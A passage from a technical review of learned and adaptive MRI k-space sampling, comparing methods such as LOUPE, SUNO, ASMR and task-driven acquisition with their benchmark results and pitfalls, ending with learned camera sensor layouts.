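Like hand-made patterns, all of these are densest at the centre of k-space, but their shapes differ. LOUPE's pattern is nearly round for brains, while for knees it takes many more samples along the left-right frequencies than along the vertical ones. Bahadir and colleagues suggest that this is due to the stronger side-to-side tissue contrast in a knee and the shape of the field of view.

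The patterns also depend on the equipment and the training method. When another group trained LOUPE on multi-coil knee data with larger grids and a straight-through gradient, the samples spread differently than in the 2019 experiment. LOUPE's patterns include few high-frequency samples, which Bahadir and colleagues attribute to the squared-error loss because it gives little weight to fine detail. An absolute-error loss gave better edges in their tests.

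Learning a sampling pattern from past scans relies on future patients resembling past ones. Bahadir and colleagues give the extreme case of a k-space value that is the same in every scan, which nobody would need to measure because the network could fill it in. Training therefore moves samples towards the parts of k-space where past patients differed from one another. If a new patient differs in another part, the image may look normal but be wrong. Bahadir and colleagues warn that a system trained only on healthy people might produce clinically useless images of sick ones.

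The Fourier transform gives some protection against this. A tiny bright spot changes every k-space reading by the same amount, so every sampling pattern picks up part of its signal. But a pattern concentrated at the centre of k-space collects mainly the spot's low spatial frequencies, so a small lesion looks blurred and faint. The network may restore the lesion or smooth it away, depending on the scans it was trained on.

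### Choosing samples during the scan

Adaptive sampling is one way to rely less on data from past patients. The scanner collects some central lines, and a network uses them to choose which lines to measure next. Experiments between 2020 and 2022 gave conflicting results on whether this helps.

*Experimental design for MRI by greedy policy search* (Bakker, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) used reinforcement learning to train a network that adds one k-space line at a time. A fixed U-Net reconstructed the image after each line, and the reward was the rise in SSIM. On single-coil knee images of 128 by 128 pixels, the scan started with 16 central lines and the network added 16 more, for a final acceleration of 4.

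They compared this network with an oracle that uses the same pattern for every patient. At each step, the oracle adds the line that most improves the average test image, which requires the complete test scans. The adaptive network reached an SSIM of 0.7230, compared with 0.7213 for the oracle and 0.6948 for random lines. The advantage over the oracle was consistent across five training runs, but it was only about 6% of the oracle's advantage over random lines. Because the oracle picks lines one by one, a fixed pattern optimised as a whole might have done better.

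Fixing fewer lines in advance raised the score about ten times as much as adaptation did. When the scan started with only 4 central lines and the method placed the other 28, keeping the total at 32, the oracle rose to 0.7421 and the adaptive network to 0.7442. Bakker and colleagues also trained a network to plan ahead for the final image instead of the next improvement. In the 28-line task it only matched the oracle, and its choices varied less from image to image. They attribute this partly to noisy gradients, since the reward for an early line depends on all later choices.

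*End-to-End Sequential Sampling and Reconstruction for MRI* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) also used small single-coil knee images, but trained the sampler and the reconstruction network together by backpropagation. The scan takes an eighth of its measurements at the centre of k-space and the rest in four rounds, reconstructing the image before each round. At an acceleration factor of 4, with free choice of points, the average SSIM was 0.929, against 0.924 for LOUPE. The adaptive system gave the better image on 97% of the 1,851 test slices, falling to 93% at a factor of 8 and 77% at a factor of 16.

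The percentages make the gain look larger than it is. A difference of 0.005 in SSIM is about a quarter of what LOUPE gains from doubling the number of samples. Adaptation also doesn't explain all of the 97%. Yin and colleagues built a control with the same architecture that received random numbers instead of measurements, so it could not adapt, and it still beat LOUPE on 74% of the slices. At a factor of 16, the control beat LOUPE on only 47% of the slices, so adaptation accounts for more of the advantage there.

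Joint training mattered more than adaptation. When Yin and colleagues trained the sampler with a fixed, pre-trained reconstruction network, the SSIM dropped from 0.929 to 0.904. The 2020 experiment also kept its reconstruction network fixed, which helps to explain why its gain was so small. Yin and colleagues tested the 2020 method on line sampling at a factor of 4. Its adaptive pattern scored 0.880, lower than both LOUPE's fixed pattern, which had a network trained for it (0.895), and the new system (0.911).

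The system also adapted to orientations that were absent from its training set. When Yin and colleagues rotated the test images of knees, the chosen samples rotated with them, which a fixed sampling pattern cannot do.

In *On learning adaptive acquisition policies for undersampled multi-coil MRI reconstruction*, Bakker, Muckley and colleagues (2022) moved the approach to multi-coil data, which is closer to clinical practice. They trained a sampling network together with the end-to-end variational network of Sriram and colleagues, reducing the 15 coils to 4 combined ones and again cropping k-space to 128 by 128. The sampling network takes the central lines as input and chooses all the other lines to acquire in a single step.

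At a factor of 4, the SSIM was 0.956 for both the new network and LOUPE, and 0.954 for evenly spaced lines. At a factor of 8, it was 0.933 for the new network, 0.914 for LOUPE and 0.913 for evenly spaced lines. Bakker and colleagues measured the mutual information between the images and the chosen patterns, which is zero if the choice of pattern doesn't depend on the patient. It was zero for the best networks. Their choices depended on the input at first but stopped doing so during training, so the gain at a factor of 8 came from finding a better fixed sampling rule. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best settings using the same scans on which they report results.

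The three experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Bakker and colleagues, 2020 | Yin and colleagues, 2021 | Bakker and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver coils | 1 | 1 | 15, combined into 4 |
| Network chooses | After every line | In four rounds | Once |
| Reconstruction | Fixed U-Net | U-Net, trained jointly | Variational network, trained jointly |
| Fixed competitor | Oracle | LOUPE | LOUPE and evenly spaced lines |
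| Did adaptation help? | Slightly | Yes | No |

The 2022 work considers three explanations for the lack of adaptation. The networks might have learned adaptive rules that failed on new scans, but they did not adapt on the training scans either. Varying the patterns might make reconstruction too hard, but larger reconstruction networks did not restore adaptation. The remaining explanation is that the variational network already tailors the reconstruction to the patient by estimating coil sensitivity maps for every slice.

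Using several coils may also reduce the benefit of adapting the choice of lines to each patient. With several coils, the best spacing between lines depends on how the coils' sensitivities vary across the body, which is similar for everyone in the same scanner. None of the three experiments isolates this effect. The number of rounds is another possible explanation, because the 2022 network received no feedback from the lines it chose. Bakker and colleagues briefly tried having it choose lines after an initial reconstruction step and found no significant difference.

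### Patterns for each scan since 2025

Recent work still chooses a separate pattern for each scan but no longer relies on a network to discover good patterns by itself. Gautam, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scan-Adaptive MRI Undersampling Using Neighbor-based Optimization (SUNO)*, first find a good pattern for each training slice by direct search, moving one line at a time to whichever free position gives the smallest reconstruction error. At an undersampling factor of 4, a knee scan has 92 of 368 lines, of which 30 stay at the centre. Trying all 276 free positions for each of the other 62 lines takes about 17,000 reconstructions, or 25 minutes per slice with a U-Net.

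At scan time, the scanner collects the central lines. The software then finds the training slice with the most similar low-resolution image and uses that slice's pattern. The lookup takes 0.85 seconds. All patterns include the central lines, but the outer lines vary from person to person. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that some of this variation may come from the search's random starting patterns rather than from anatomy.

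The SUNO experiments used full-size multi-coil data, with 104 knee slices and 60 brain slices held out for testing, and retrained the reconstruction networks for each sampling pattern. The comparison methods included SeqMRI, the 2021 system of Yin and colleagues extended to multiple coils, and BASS, a search method by Zibetti and co-workers that finds one pattern for a whole dataset. The table gives the PSNR on knees.

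| Pattern | Differs between scans | Variational network, factor 4 | Variational network, factor 8 | MoDL, factor 4 | MoDL, factor 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | No | 31.56 | 27.86 | 30.67 | 27.56 |
| SeqMRI | Yes | 31.58 | 28.90 | 31.50 | 26.30 |
| LOUPE | No | 32.00 | 29.51 | 31.63 | 28.56 |
| BASS | No | 32.48 | 29.99 | 31.67 | 28.99 |
| SUNO | Yes | 32.55 | 29.57 | 31.74 | 28.66 |

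SUNO came first at a factor of 4, less than 0.1 decibels ahead of BASS. At a factor of 8, BASS came first by 0.3 to 0.4 decibels. With a third reconstruction method, which trains on each scan separately, SUNO came first at both factors. It also had the highest PSNR on brains in every setting. The learned patterns mostly differ by a few tenths of a decibel, while scores vary by about 3 decibels from one slice to the next.

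The advantage that Yin and colleagues found in 2021 did not appear in this setting. Across two anatomies, two acceleration factors and three reconstruction methods, SeqMRI had a lower PSNR than LOUPE's fixed pattern in 11 of 12 comparisons. SeqMRI trains on SSIM, which may put it at a disadvantage on PSNR, but it had the higher SSIM in only 5 of the 12. The number of coils and the size of k-space both differed from the 2021 experiments, so the cause is uncertain.

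Gautam and colleagues also estimated the most that adaptation could gain by running the search on the test slices themselves, using the complete data that a real scan would lack. With MoDL at a factor of 4, this gave 31.87 decibels, only 0.2 above BASS. At a factor of 8 it gave 29.60, 0.6 above BASS and 0.9 above SUNO. A tailored pattern can therefore help when samples are scarce, but the most similar training slice is a poor guide to that pattern.

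Even this ceiling depends on where the search begins. In a test on 50 knee slices at a factor of 8, searches that began from LOUPE's pattern ended 1.3 decibels higher than searches that began from random lines, a larger difference than between any two of the better patterns in the table. Adapting the reconstruction by fine-tuning MoDL on the 30 training slices most similar to the patient's also raised the PSNR at a factor of 4 by 0.3 decibels, about three times SUNO's lead over LOUPE.

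A test on 115 knee images with expert-labelled abnormalities gave a similar ranking, with BASS ahead at a factor of 8. But the score covers the whole image, and a lesion is only a small part of it, so a pattern could score well and still lose the lesion. Gautam and colleagues report that no pattern recovered certain small structures at a factor of 8, and that the networks sometimes distorted or invented small features in brain images.

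KELP, by Dhar and colleagues, replaces the lookup with a mask-predicting network trained on patterns from SUNO's search. On multi-coil knees with MoDL, it reached 32.79 decibels at a factor of 4, against 32.69 for SUNO and 31.69 for LOUPE. At a factor of 8, it reached 28.73, against 28.06 for SUNO and 27.49 for LOUPE. Keeping the sampler's U-Net fixed while MoDL trained, instead of updating the two in turn, lowered the result by 0.4 decibels at a factor of 4 and 0.2 at 8. Predicting a mask takes 10.5 milliseconds, regardless of the size of the training set.

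These results favour adaptation more than SUNO's own experiments did, but Dhar and colleagues did not include BASS, the fixed pattern that had beaten SUNO. With MoDL at a factor of 4, SUNO leads LOUPE by 0.1 decibels in one paper and by 1.0 in the other, although both papers use knee scans from the same archive and the two teams share members. A discrepancy this large between two set-ups makes it hard to rank methods across papers. Gautam and colleagues write that the question of fixed versus adaptive sampling "remains open".

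Sampling patterns are harder to optimize for films of the beating heart, because the search has to reconstruct a whole film to test each pattern. *Scan-Adaptive Dynamic MRI Undersampling Using a Dictionary of Efficiently Learned Patterns* speeds up the search by moving several lines at once to random free positions and keeping the best of a limited number of trials. When a scan begins, the software has only the central data of the first frame. It compares this frame with groups of three consecutive frames from each training film, since the heart may be at any point in its cycle, and uses the pattern of the closest film. On a public and an in-house dataset, the method raised PSNR by 2 to 3 decibels, and radiologists rated its images higher.

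### What archived scans leave out

Deleting data from a finished scan reproduces the missing information but not the effects of collecting the remaining lines in a different order. Patient movement halfway through a scan corrupts the lines collected afterwards, so the damage depends on the order of collection. Archived lines were collected in the original scan's order, which may not be the order the learned pattern would need. The signal also fades after each radio pulse, so when a scanner collects four lines per pulse, the fourth is weaker than the first. A new pattern would change the positions of lines in that sequence, and therefore their strength, which the simulation ignores.

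Simulations also leave out the hardware errors that a learned pattern would produce, because the archived lines contain only the errors of the standard scan. Adaptive methods need time to choose which lines to measure. SUNO's 0.85 seconds would fit between two pulses of the fastMRI protocol, which are at least 2.2 seconds apart, but a method that took a minute would get the same score in simulation.

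Archives contain only completed scans. Bahadir and colleagues point out that complete scans may be impossible in the abdomen, which moves with every breath, and in young children. The patients who would benefit most from a faster scan are therefore missing from both training and testing.

To save computing time, Yin and colleagues and the 2022 multi-coil study by Bakker and colleagues kept only the central 128 by 128 points of k-space. For a scan of 320 by 320 points with half-millimetre pixels, this enlarges the pixels to 1.25 millimetres. An acceleration factor of 4 then means acquiring 32 of the central 128 lines, and the score excludes the fine detail that is hardest to recover. Bakker and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study.

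Using already processed data can inflate image quality scores. Many scanners enlarge an image by surrounding the measured k-space with zeros before the inverse Fourier transform. Suppose a scanner measured 160 lines and padded them to 320. A researcher who computes k-space from the finished image and keeps 80 lines will report an acceleration factor of 4, but if all 80 are among the measured lines, the true factor is 2. Learned sampling patterns are especially prone to this error because training quickly shifts samples away from the empty outer lines.

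Shimron, Tamir, Wang and Lustig (2022) called such cases "data crimes" in *Implicit Data Crimes*. They tested how zero-padding and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save storage, affect three kinds of reconstruction: compressed sensing, a learned dictionary of image patches, and a deep network. All three scored better on more heavily processed data. In some cases the error fell by 25 to 48%, although the methods had not improved.

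Finished images usually also lack the phase of the original signal, which makes the task easier too. Without phase, the reading at any point in k-space determines the reading at the opposite point. If one is 3 + 2i, the other must be 3 − 2i, so a sampler only needs to measure one point from each pair. This doesn't work in a real scan, because the phase varies across the body. LOUPE's first brain experiments used data without phase, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and so did the brain test in the 2020 work on adaptive sampling. The knee experiments used k-space data from the scanner, as did the multi-coil comparisons of SUNO and KELP.

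Processing can easily affect the reference images even when researchers start from raw data. In the cardiac work, the reference images for the in-house collection were reconstructed from zero-padded k-space. Whether this raised the scores depends on whether the padded lines also counted towards the acceleration factor.

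## Radiology experiments judged by diagnosis or segmentation

A sampling pattern can produce images that score well on quality but don't show a lesion, so some researchers have trained the acquisition directly for a clinical task, such as detecting disease in a slice or segmenting a tumour. As in the two-pixel example, a different loss can favour different measurements. Nearly all of these studies simulate fast scans by deleting data from archived scans.

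### Detecting disease without an image

*Learning to Accelerate MR Screenings* argues that requiring a high-quality image limits how much a scan can be sped up, and proposes inferring the diagnosis directly from the raw measurements. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *One Network to Solve Them All*, cite two earlier CT systems, from 2018 and 2019, that detect lung nodules and bleeding inside the skull from the scanner's readings without reconstructing a slice. The CT equivalent of a learned sampling pattern would be a learned choice of X-ray angles, or of the dose at each angle.

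Singhal, Sudarshan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Feasibility of Machine Learning Augmented Magnetic Resonance*, developed an MRI method called EMRT. It trains a classifier on scans with randomly chosen columns of k-space, then draws 100 random masks and keeps the one with the highest estimated mutual information between the measurement and the disease label. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the label before the scan minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The first term is the same for every mask, so EMRT ranks the masks by estimating only the second, using the classifier's average log-probability for the correct label. An imperfect classifier overestimates the remaining uncertainty, so a good mask can score badly if the classifier cannot use the data from that mask.

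*Adaptive Sampling of k-space in Magnetic Resonance for Rapid Pathology Prediction* (Yen, Singhal and colleagues, 2024) introduces ASMR, which replaces the random draw with reinforcement learning and has two training stages.

1. A classifier learns to detect disease from archived scans with most columns missing. It trains on many sampling rates, so it can judge any partial scan, and its weights then stay fixed.
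2. A second network, the policy, starts with an empty k-space and adds one column at a time, based on the data collected so far. After each column, the policy receives the log of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. If a new column raises the probability of a tear from 0.3 to 0.6 in a knee that has one, the reward rises from −1.20 to −0.51.

ASMR is not joint optimisation in the strict sense, because the classifier never adapts to the policy. The knee and brain labels come from fastMRI+, a set of clinical annotations for the fastMRI scans. For prostates, a radiologist's score of at least 3 on the standard five-point scale counts as significant cancer. Disease is rare in these collections (3.6% of the knee training slices show a sprained anterior cruciate ligament, or ACL), so the policy trains on equal numbers of healthy and diseased slices. Without this balance,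 it did worse at every sampling rate.

The table gives each method's AUC, in percent, for telling diseased slices from healthy ones when the method collects 8% of k-space (32 of 400 columns in a knee scan). For the comparison, Yen and colleagues retrained LOUPE with a classifier in place of its reconstruction network.

| Finding | EMRT | LOUPE | ASMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee: ACL sprain | 88.5 | 91.4 | 93.8 |
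| Knee: meniscus tear | 91.3 | 92.1 | 94.7 |
| Knee: other abnormality | 81.1 | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| Brain: oedema | 82.1 | 81.1 | 86.8 |
| Brain: enlarged ventricles | 89.4 | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| Brain: mass | 82.4 | 83.5 | 87.7 |
| Brain: any abnormality | 75.0 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| Prostate: significant cancer | 83.5 | 79.7 | 78.7 |

ASMR came within 2% of a classifier that uses the complete scan on six of the eight tasks. It also had the highest AUC on six of the eight. On prostate cancer, the best of EMRT's 100 random masks beat ASMR by almost 5 points, though the prostate test set contains only 47 scans.

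Better sampling explains only part of ASMR's lead. Yen and colleagues tested ASMR's classifier with randomly chosen columns, concentrated near the centre of k-space. ASMR's sampling policy beat these random columns by an average of only 1.3 points on knees, 2.0 on brains and 2.3 on prostates. On knees, ASMR beat LOUPE by an average of 3.0 points and EMRT by 5.0, even though EMRT uses the same family of random masks. Much of the advantage on knees therefore seems to come from the classifier, which trains on many sampling rates at once, while LOUPE and EMRT train one classifier for each rate.

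The comparison with a policy trained for image quality has a similar problem. Yen and colleagues trained the 2020 method of Bakker and colleagues, which picks lines to improve the image, and passed its choices to ASMR's classifiers. The resulting AUC was 2.9 points below ASMR's on knees and 7 points below on brains. This suggests that the diagnostic loss matters. However, random columns were only 2 points behind ASMR on brains, so the image-trained policy did worse there than random selection. The classifiers had trained on random masks, which may have made them perform worse on unfamiliar patterns.

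A system with a high AUC can also produce many false alarms when disease is rare. Yen and colleagues report results at a threshold that catches about 90% of diseased slices. At that threshold, their prostate system correctly clears only 50% of healthy slices when it uses 8% of k-space. Out of 1,000 slices, 60 of them showing cancer, it would flag 54 with cancer and about 470 healthy ones. The ACL results are better, with about 32 sprains caught, 4 missed and 160 false alarms per 1,000 slices. Yen and colleagues warn that false positives in mass screening harm patients and raise costs, and they call for extensive clinical trials.

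### One sequence for every patient

Yen and colleagues argued that a sampling pattern should adapt to the data already collected. Their evidence was that ASMR beat a fixed, greedily chosen sequence of columns by 1.9 points on knees, 7.0 on brains and 9.8 on prostates. But this fixed sequence did worse on average than random columns, so it was a weak baseline.

In *Disentangling Policy Design in Task-Driven MRI Acquisition* (November 2026), Puglisi, Jaubert and colleagues directly tested whether adapting the acquisition to each patient helps. Using ASMR's original code, they trained a version of the policy whose only input is the number of columns left in the budget, so it learns one sequence for all patients. Over five training runs on three knee tasks, this version matched or exceeded the adaptive policy in average AUC.

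They got the same result in their own set-up, which covers three findings and lets the policy collect up to 32 of 128 readouts (lines of measurements). The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), in percent, which reflects the share of flagged slices that are truly diseased across all thresholds. Guessing would score about 10% for meniscus tears, 2% for joint effusion (fluid in the knee) and 27% for brain abnormalities.

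| Finding | Policy | 4 readouts | 8 readouts | 16 readouts | 32 readouts | Complete scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meniscus tear | Adaptive | 45.4 | 51.9 | 57.5 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Meniscus tear | Same for all | 47.9 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Joint effusion | Adaptive | 53.5 | 57.2 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Joint effusion | Same for all | 54.1 | 56.6 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 57.3 |
| Brain abnormality | Adaptive | 66.8 | 70.6 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
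| Brain abnormality | Same for all | 66.1 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.3 |

The differences between the two policies are no larger than the variation between training runs. Planning ahead did not help consistently either, since a policy trained to improve the next prediction did about as well as one trained on the rewards of the whole scan. These results agree with the 2022 multi-coil experiment on image quality, in which the best networks stopped adapting to the patient during training.

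The direction of the readouts mattered more. With only 4 readouts, vertical lines of k-space beat radial spokes by 7.0 points for meniscus tears, and horizontal lines beat vertical ones by 4.1 points for joint effusion. A policy that could mix all three did about as well as the best single kind for each task.

A scan can still adapt by varying its length. Puglisi and colleagues stopped the scan once the classifier was confident enough, within limits of 2 and 32 readouts. With a confidence threshold of 95%, slices with a meniscus tear took 30.2 readouts on average and slices without one took 9.9. But tear-free slices from the part of the knee where tears usually occur took 26.4, so most of the saving came from slices where a tear was unlikely from the start.

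Training the pattern and the classifier together was the least reliable approach in these tests. With 4 readouts, LOUPE performed at chance on all three tasks in all five runs. It trained reliably with 16 or more, but with 32 readouts it reached an AUPRC of 48.1 for meniscus tears, compared with 61.4 for the adaptive policy with its pre-trained classifier. LOUPE's restriction to vertical lines explains little of the gap, since the policy reached 59.8 with vertical lines alone.

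Puglisi and colleagues simulated their scans from finished images, which they shrank to 128 by 128 pixels and set to zero phase. As in LOUPE's first brain experiments, removing the phase makes the task easier than it is with real scans, because 32 lines can then contain as much information as 64. That may be why a quarter of the data was enough to match the complete scan. The retest of ASMR used the original complex data, so the finding about adaptation does not depend on this simplification.

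### Two decisions in one session

*The MRI Scanner as a Diagnostic* (Du, Dharmakumar and Tsaftaris, 2024) trained a policy that picks samples for each patient and infers a single disease from them. Doctors usually also want to know how severe a disease is. *Active Sampling for MRI-based Sequential Decision Making* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the policy to decide both whether a disease is present and how severe it is in one scan, for ACL sprains and for loss of cartilage thickness.

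In a preliminary test, they trained separate policies for detecting the disease and grading its severity. The two policies' choices became more similar between the 4th and 14th sampling steps, so some lines could serve both decisions. The combined system has a classifier for each decision, and its policy uses features from both to choose the next line. Early in the scan, the reward depends mainly on detecting the disease, and the emphasis then shifts to severity. The severity reward is switched off for patients classified as healthy. The severity classifier starts from the disease classifier's weights because few scans have severity labels.

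Du and colleagues report the highest AUC among the undersampled methods in most settings. Their results also leave open whether the scan needs to adapt to each patient. A fixed sequence that acquires the lines for detection first and then those for grading might do as well, particularly if the scanner could stop early for patients without the disease.

### Masks trained for segmentation

Segmentation gives more detailed feedback than a yes-or-no diagnosis because every pixel has a label. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for a perfect match.

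SemuNet (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) jointly trains a sampling pattern, a reconstruction network and a segmentation network that outlines seven brain tissues. Its loss is the absolute error of the image plus 0.1 times the segmentation error. In the table, the fixed patterns use the same two networks, and "LOUPE, then segmentation" trains the pattern for image quality first and the segmentation network afterwards.

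| Share of k-space | Better of two fixed patterns | LOUPE, then segmentation | SemuNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.739 | 0.762 | 0.768 |
| 10% | 0.705 | 0.729 | 0.751 |
| 5% | 0.666 | 0.710 | 0.725 |

Learning the pattern for image quality accounts for most of the improvement over the fixed patterns at 20% and 5%, and about half at 10%. Adding the segmentation loss gave another 0.006 to 0.022. SemuNet, which uses this loss, also produced slightly better images than LOUPE. These results come from only five patients, four for training and one for testing, and the paper does not report how much they would vary between patients.

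In 2023 Weber and colleagues used ProM, their method for learning a mask without a reconstruction network, to train masks for segmentation. They froze a U-Net trained on complete scans and adjusted only the mask. The best masks differed between the heart, the brain and the knee. Weber and colleagues suggest that this reflects the shapes in the images, since hearts are mostly elliptical while knees contain many vertical edges. The masks trained for segmentation also looked substantially different from masks trained for image quality on the same organ.

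The next table gives the Dice scores. Complete scans reached 0.855 for the heart and 0.772 for brain tumours. IGS is an earlier method that repeatedly adds the lines that contribute most to the loss.

| Scan and acceleration | Evenly spaced lines | IGS, whole lines | ProM, whole lines | Random points, dense at centre | ProM, single points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, factor 8 | 0.671 | 0.828 | 0.762 | 0.847 | 0.839 |
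| Heart, factor 16 | 0.645 | 0.745 | 0.717 | 0.644 | 0.789 |
| Brain tumour, factor 8 | 0.596 | 0.716 | 0.646 | 0.733 | 0.739 |
| Brain tumour, factor 16 | 0.589 | 0.651 | 0.537 | 0.597 | 0.735 |

At a factor of 8, random points did about as well as the learned ones, but at 16 the learned points were much better. However, an ordinary two-dimensional scan has to collect whole lines, and ProM did worse than IGS on lines in every case. For brain tumours at a factor of 16, it also did worse than evenly spaced lines. The results on single points are good evidence for fitting the mask to the task, but ProM's largest gains apply only to scans that can choose such points. Weber and colleagues also computed the k-space data for hearts and brains from finished images.

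TACKLE, by Wu and co-workers (2024), likewise learns a single pattern for each task. According to Puglisi and colleagues, it trains the pattern together with a network for segmentation or disease classification. *Information-Theoretic Optimization for Task-Adapted Compressed Sensing Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2026) reports that TACKLE can also focus the reconstruction on a region of interest. The paper proposes replacing such task-specific losses with a single criterion, choosing the samples that give the most information about the task within the measurement budget. EMRT estimated this criterion with its classifier.

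### Separate training as a competitor

A jointly trained system should beat a good image reconstruction followed by a good segmentation network. Morshuis, Hein and Baumgartner (2025), in *Understanding Benefits and Pitfalls of Current Methods*, tested this on two datasets of multi-coil knee scans, K2S and SKM-TEA. They rebuilt seven published approaches with the same network components and training procedure. The sampling masks were fixed, so the experiment tested joint training of the networks, not of the acquisition.

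The simplest approach fills the missing measurements with zeros, applies an inverse Fourier transform and segments the flawed image. Three others first reconstruct the image with compressed sensing, a U-Net or an unrolled network, then segment it. The last three combine reconstruction and segmentation. RecSeg trains two consecutive networks on the reconstruction and segmentation losses, TwoDec shares one encoder between the tasks, and RegSeg finishes its training on the segmentation loss alone. The table gives Dice scores.

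| Approach | K2S, factor 8 | K2S, factor 32 | SKM-TEA, factor 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete scan | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.854 |
| Zero-filling, then segmentation | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.837 |
| Compressed sensing, then segmentation | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.839 |
| U-Net, then segmentation | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.839 |
| Unrolled network, then segmentation | not tested | not tested | 0.843 |
| RecSeg | 0.941 | 0.933 | 0.816 |
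| TwoDec | 0.933 | 0.929 | 0.811 |
| RegSeg | 0.937 | 0.932 | 0.838 |

Compressed sensing and the unrolled network, the two approaches that keep the image consistent with the measured data, scored best. RecSeg and TwoDec matched the others on K2S but scored below even zero-filling on SKM-TEA at a factor of 16, although Morshuis and colleagues had tuned the weight of TwoDec's segmentation loss for that test. They recommend training the two steps separately, which leaves fewer settings to tune.

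The gaps are small compared with the variation between patients, and the zero-filled images left little room for improvement. At a factor of 32 on K2S, skipping reconstruction lowered Dice by only 0.004 compared with the best approaches that included it, and the complete scan was only 0.013 better. Most of the tissue to outline there was bone, which is large and easy to see, so small lesions would be a harder test.

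Image quality did not predict segmentation quality. Among scans with the same approach, the correlation between PSNR and Dice ranged from 0 to −0.20. On K2S at a factor of 8, RegSeg's internal images had an SSIM of 0.477, against 0.857 for zero-filling, but the two had almost the same Dice score. These results support choosing samples by the task instead of by image quality. They also set a demanding baseline for that approach. SemuNet's comparison with LOUPE did not include a reconstruction that enforces agreement with the data.

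### What the scan gives up

If a network diagnoses a patient from 8% of k-space, a radiologist has no proper image with which to check the diagnosis. The classifiers do compute a rough image internally, but Yen and colleagues point out that, in an earlier reconstruction challenge, some abnormalities were already missing from images made with 12.5% of k-space. A doctor who doubts the diagnosis would therefore need to order another scan.

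Radiologists also notice things that nobody asked about, such as a bone tumour in a knee scanned for a torn ligament. A scan trained for one disease may not collect the data that would show another. In Puglisi and colleagues' comparison of readout directions, horizontal lines were best for joint effusion. For meniscus tears, they were 9 points of AUPRC worse than vertical lines with 4 readouts, but only 1 point worse with 32, so the problem is most serious in the fastest scans. The policies that chose these lines were trained to find tears, so lines chosen for effusion would probably do even worse on tears.

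A reconstruction network can also lose findings, but this is easier to repair than a loss during acquisition. *MOST* (Jeong, Chun and Lee, 2024) tuned one MRI reconstruction network for four tasks in turn. By the end, image quality (SSIM) had fallen from 0.977 to 0.866, and the Dice score for brain tumours from 0.564 to 0.445. When training also reused scans from ten earlier patients and kept an image-quality term in the loss, the SSIM was 0.971 and the Dice score rose to 0.642. This worked because the measurements still contained the information, whereas retraining cannot restore lines that the scanner never collected.

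One reply is that such scans are meant for people who would otherwise have no MRI. Du and colleagues see them as a use for cheap, portable scanners, not as a replacement for general diagnostic MRI. A positive result would lead to a full scan, and a person with a negative result would be no worse off than without a scan. This argument holds for screening, provided people do not take a negative result as proof that they are healthy, but not for patients with symptoms, who would have had a full scan anyway.

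Another reply is to train for a broader target, as ASMR does with its catch-all category for the brain. But that category had the lowest AUC of the eight tasks, and it covers only findings that someone has labelled.

For segmentation, giving up the image may be unnecessary, since the separate methods in the 2025 comparison produced an image and still had the best Dice scores. For diagnosis, the scanner could collect the most informative lines first and give a provisional answer while the patient is still in the machine. It would then continue only if the answer is uncertain or the patient needs a complete image for other reasons. The early lines count towards the full scan, so they would not have to be collected again.

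## Simulated cameras trained together with vision networks

A camera's lens, filters and pixels are fixed at manufacture, and building a new camera to test each design would be slow and expensive. Most researchers therefore train the design in simulation, using existing photographs as the scenes. Such a simulation cannot reveal errors in its own model or recover information that the original photographs had already lost.

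Many of these cameras are for cars. The usual score for segmentation is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over the classes. A perfect score is 1.

### Where to put the pixels

Ordinary sensors have a uniform grid of pixels, which suits a camera whose subject is unknown. In pictures taken from a car, distant vehicles and pedestrians are small and cluster near the horizon, while the road, which has little detail, fills the bottom. *Differentiable Sensor Layouts for End-to-End Learning of Task-Specific Camera Parameters* (Sommerhoff, Agnihotri et al., 2023) redistributes a fixed number of pixels during training.

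Positions on their sensor run from −1 to 1 in each direction. A point at position p on the uniform grid moves to

φ(p) = p(1 − θ) / (1 + θ − 2θ|p|)

where θ is trainable and has one value for each direction. A value of 0 leaves the grid unchanged, and a positive value pulls pixels towards the centre. For photographs of faces on a sensor of 8 by 8 pixels, training chose 0.32 in one direction and 0.08 in the other. A value of 0.32 makes the pixels next to the centre about 40% narrower than on a uniform grid and those at the edge almost 60% wider.

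Each pixel records the photograph's average brightness over its area, and this average changes smoothly as the pixel's borders move. For example, if a pixel is 10 units wide with an average brightness of 50, and the photograph's brightness at the pixel's right border is 90, moving that border outwards by 0.1 raises the average by about (90 − 50)/10 × 0.1 = 0.4. The network receives the readings as if they came from a uniform grid, so the picture looks stretched where pixels are dense. For segmentation, the software undoes this stretching in the network's output before calculating the loss.

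The table compares uniform and learned layouts, each with its own trained network. Scores are accuracy for digits and faces, and mIoU for street scenes.

| Pictures | Pixels | Uniform layout | Learned layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 4 × 4 | 83.6% | 90.9% |
| Faces, 40 attributes (CelebA) | 8 × 8 | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| Faces, 40 attributes (CelebA) | 16 × 16 | 88.4% | 88.6% |
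| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 129 × 65 | 0.371 | 0.394 |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 257 × 129 | 0.508 | 0.541 |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 513 × 257 | 0.640 | 0.647 |

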